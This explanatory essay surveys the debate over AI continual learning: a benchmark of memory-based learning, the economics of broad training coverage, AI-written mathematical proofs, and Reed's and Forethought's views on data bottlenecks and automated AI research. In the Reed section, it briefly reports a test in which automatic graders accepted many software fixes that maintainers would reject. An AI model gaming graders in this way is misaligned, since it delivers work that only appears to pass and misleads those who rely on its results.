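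Continual learning means that a model keeps gaining knowledge and skill from experience after its release. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that its absence was a major reason why companies hadn't replaced more office workers with AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers him at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel gives the example of writing an essay with a model. The model's suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs, then improve in response to his rewrites, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. He compares the usual remedy, better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

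Mowshowitz replies that a user could save examples of the rewritten paragraphs and include them in every prompt. A model with a million-token context can read a lot of notes, and a programmer can explain in a comment why code is written a certain way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly expects written memories and long contexts to become quite useful substitutes for continual learning during 2026 and 2027.

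*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such substitutes work. It contains six series of related problems, such as tracking radio transmitters and forecasting sales, in which lessons from early problems help with later ones. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. The system can run up to 15 searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so the system has to notice that part of what it knows is out of date.

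Each system also tackled every problem without any memory of the others. The team could then measure the benefit of experience as

(average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

If a system averages 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context, gained 25.4% of the available points.

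More elaborate memory systems did no better. With GPT-5.4, plain context captured 20.1%, a system that stores and retrieves selected memories 20.2%, and one that maintains a written playbook only 8.6%, at more than three times the cost. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. On a series about disease outbreaks, the best system learned almost nothing because correlations misled it.

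The results also give little support to the idea that stronger models learn more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though the margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Flash captured 16.4% and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6.2%. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so these comparisons don't directly test the effect of scale.

Nobody tested people on the same problems, so the 25.4% figure doesn't show how models compare with people, and even an ideal learner might not reach the maximum score. The figure also dates from June 2026. The leading models that summer hardly improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game either, but by November some improved almost as much as people did. Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that update a model's parameters as it works. Such updates could make learning last, but they could also damage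 abilities the model already has.

In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought human learning on the job was the same kind of process as reinforcement learning, but that people were better at judging whether an attempt went well and learned more from each attempt.

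If AI does learn on the job, thousands of copies of a model could pool what they learn, whereas a person's lessons stay mostly with that person. Patel thinks this could produce an explosion in AI ability even without better algorithms. Each copy could learn less from a day's work than a person does, and the system could still learn more overall.

### Can broad coverage replace efficient learning?

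A year later, Patel considered whether AI companies need efficient learning at all. A company can spend an enormous amount teaching a model a skill because it pays once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model can therefore be very profitable even if it has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, while a human who needed to do the same would never be worth training.

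Suppose an employer spends $50,000 to train a person who then does a job 10,000 times, and a developer spends $50 million to teach a model to do the job equally well.

| Number of times the model does the job | Training cost per job, model | Training cost per job, person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $5 |
| 10 million | $5 | $5 |
| 1 billion | 5 cents | $5 |

The model costs a thousand times as much to train, but it becomes the cheaper option after 10 million jobs. Coverage fails when people need a skill only a thousand times, or need a slightly different version each time, because a developer can't recover the cost of teaching it.

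Patel describes how much that teaching requires. Developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to demonstrate the work and write grading rules. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

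He expects this approach to do well in office work, since much of what analysts and accountants do is common and predictable. It should do less well in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### What the mathematical proofs show

The strongest evidence that AI can become very capable before it learns as humans do comes from results released in November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

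The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of terms in both formulas grows very quickly with the table's size. Shortcuts keep the number of additions and multiplications manageable for the determinant. The new proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

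Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Days earlier, Aaronson (2026) had reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has major consequences for the study of prime numbers. That proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In the same week as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had checked and simplified the result.

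So a system can surpass the best human experts in a field without learning from as little data as people do. The models behind these proofs presumably trained on about as much text as other frontier models, which is trillions of words and far more than any mathematician has read.

This also went beyond recalling answers, since nobody had proved these conjectures before. But broad coverage of known techniques may explain much of the success. Aaronson says that both VP ≠ VNP proofs seem to use a complicated compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". A model that knows nearly every published technique, and can keep combining them for as long as its developer will pay, might find a proof without being quick to learn anything new. It may also have learned a lot from its own failed attempts, but no one has measured how much.

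Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this approach because a proof can be written out in full and a computer can check it. Developers can therefore give models almost unlimited practice with reliable grading, which they can't do for most other work.

### Skills that leave no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at a skill without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most valuable skills, unlike mathematics or programming. For most jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of the work itself. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. A model may therefore write well about how to negotiate a deal without being able to negotiate one.

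This is an objection to the fourth step of the scaling argument as well as to coverage. If there are no relevant examples, even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency does not help. The comparison with humans only partly supports him, since people do learn these skills. But they learn them by doing the work, with colleagues and customers who react to what they do, and a model in a data centre has no access to that experience.

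Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. A model that practises on a simulated task learns to succeed in the simulation, which may not be the same as doing the real task. He mentions a test of fixing software faults in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. A simulator also can't contain information that doesn't exist until someone acts, such as what customers will pay for a new product that nobody has offered them yet.

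He concludes that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. Progress would depend on deploying models throughout the economy, which is slow and visible. Companies and governments that hold records of real work would have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI developers might take over one industry at a time to get the data they need.

The proofs of November 2026 fit this account, since they came from a field where the work consists of text. Learning in unfamiliar games fits it less well, since the models worked out the rules during play. But those games give immediate and exact feedback, unlike Reed's examples, such as running a large company.

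### Could automated research solve the data problem?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that today's methods would need far too much data to automate the whole economy. It expects AI companies to get around this by automating AI research first. These automated researchers, working inside a data centre, would then invent an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as a person and would learn other jobs from modest amounts of data. Patel describes the AI companies' plan in much the same way.

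In this scenario, AI can become advanced without learning efficiently, and efficient learning comes later as a result. The self-reinforcing phase begins when a company could make about as much progress with only its AI researchers as with only its human ones. Forethought expects the first AI researchers to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but still worse at learning from little data.

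That weakness would cause what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models are good at working with transformers because people have written millions of explanations and programs about them. If AI invents a replacement, there will be only a handful of papers about it, which won't be enough for a learner that needs many examples. The AI systems doing the research could be less capable with their own invention than with the transformer. They could write their own textbooks and exercises, but this takes time and computation.

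A second slowdown comes from data quality. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-built software. To surpass the best experts, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

Forethought argues that neither obstacle would stop progress from accelerating, because each would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But this conclusion depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. If the first advance took 50% longer, the second 200% longer and the third 500% longer, all three would take 18 months and progress wouldn't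 accelerate. Forethought expects better learning methods to reduce the paradigm tax over time, and would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the length of the whole phase.

Reed and Forethought mainly disagree about whether AI researchers could develop a good learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed doubts they could. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game. Forethought also points out that the human ability to learn evolved for hunting, yet people can use it to learn physics, while Reed points out that this ability was tested in the real world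 as it evolved.

They also disagree about how hard the missing data would be to collect. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation. Many firms would refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects most to agree once a competitor has adopted AI. This is a good plan for common jobs, which people learn by watching and doing. It is weaker for skills that few people have, and it doesn't help with information that doesn't exist until someone acts.

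### What each view predicts

| View | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Scaling through human-like learning | Larger models need fewer and fewer examples of new tasks, and their general ability rises along with this |
| Broad coverage | AI takes over common tasks first, and developers keep paying for expert data in each new field |
| Practice through deployment | Models stay uneven, and improve outside programming and mathematics mainly where companies put them to work |
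| Automated research first | AI research speeds up before most other work changes, and efficient learning comes out of that research |

Several of these outcomes could occur together for some years. On all but the first view, we would expect the models we see in late 2026, which are extraordinary at mathematics and programming and much less dependable elsewhere. The predictions of the last two views differ only for the period after AI has taken over most AI research. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year of that point. Reed expects a much slower spread, as companies gather experience in one field after another.
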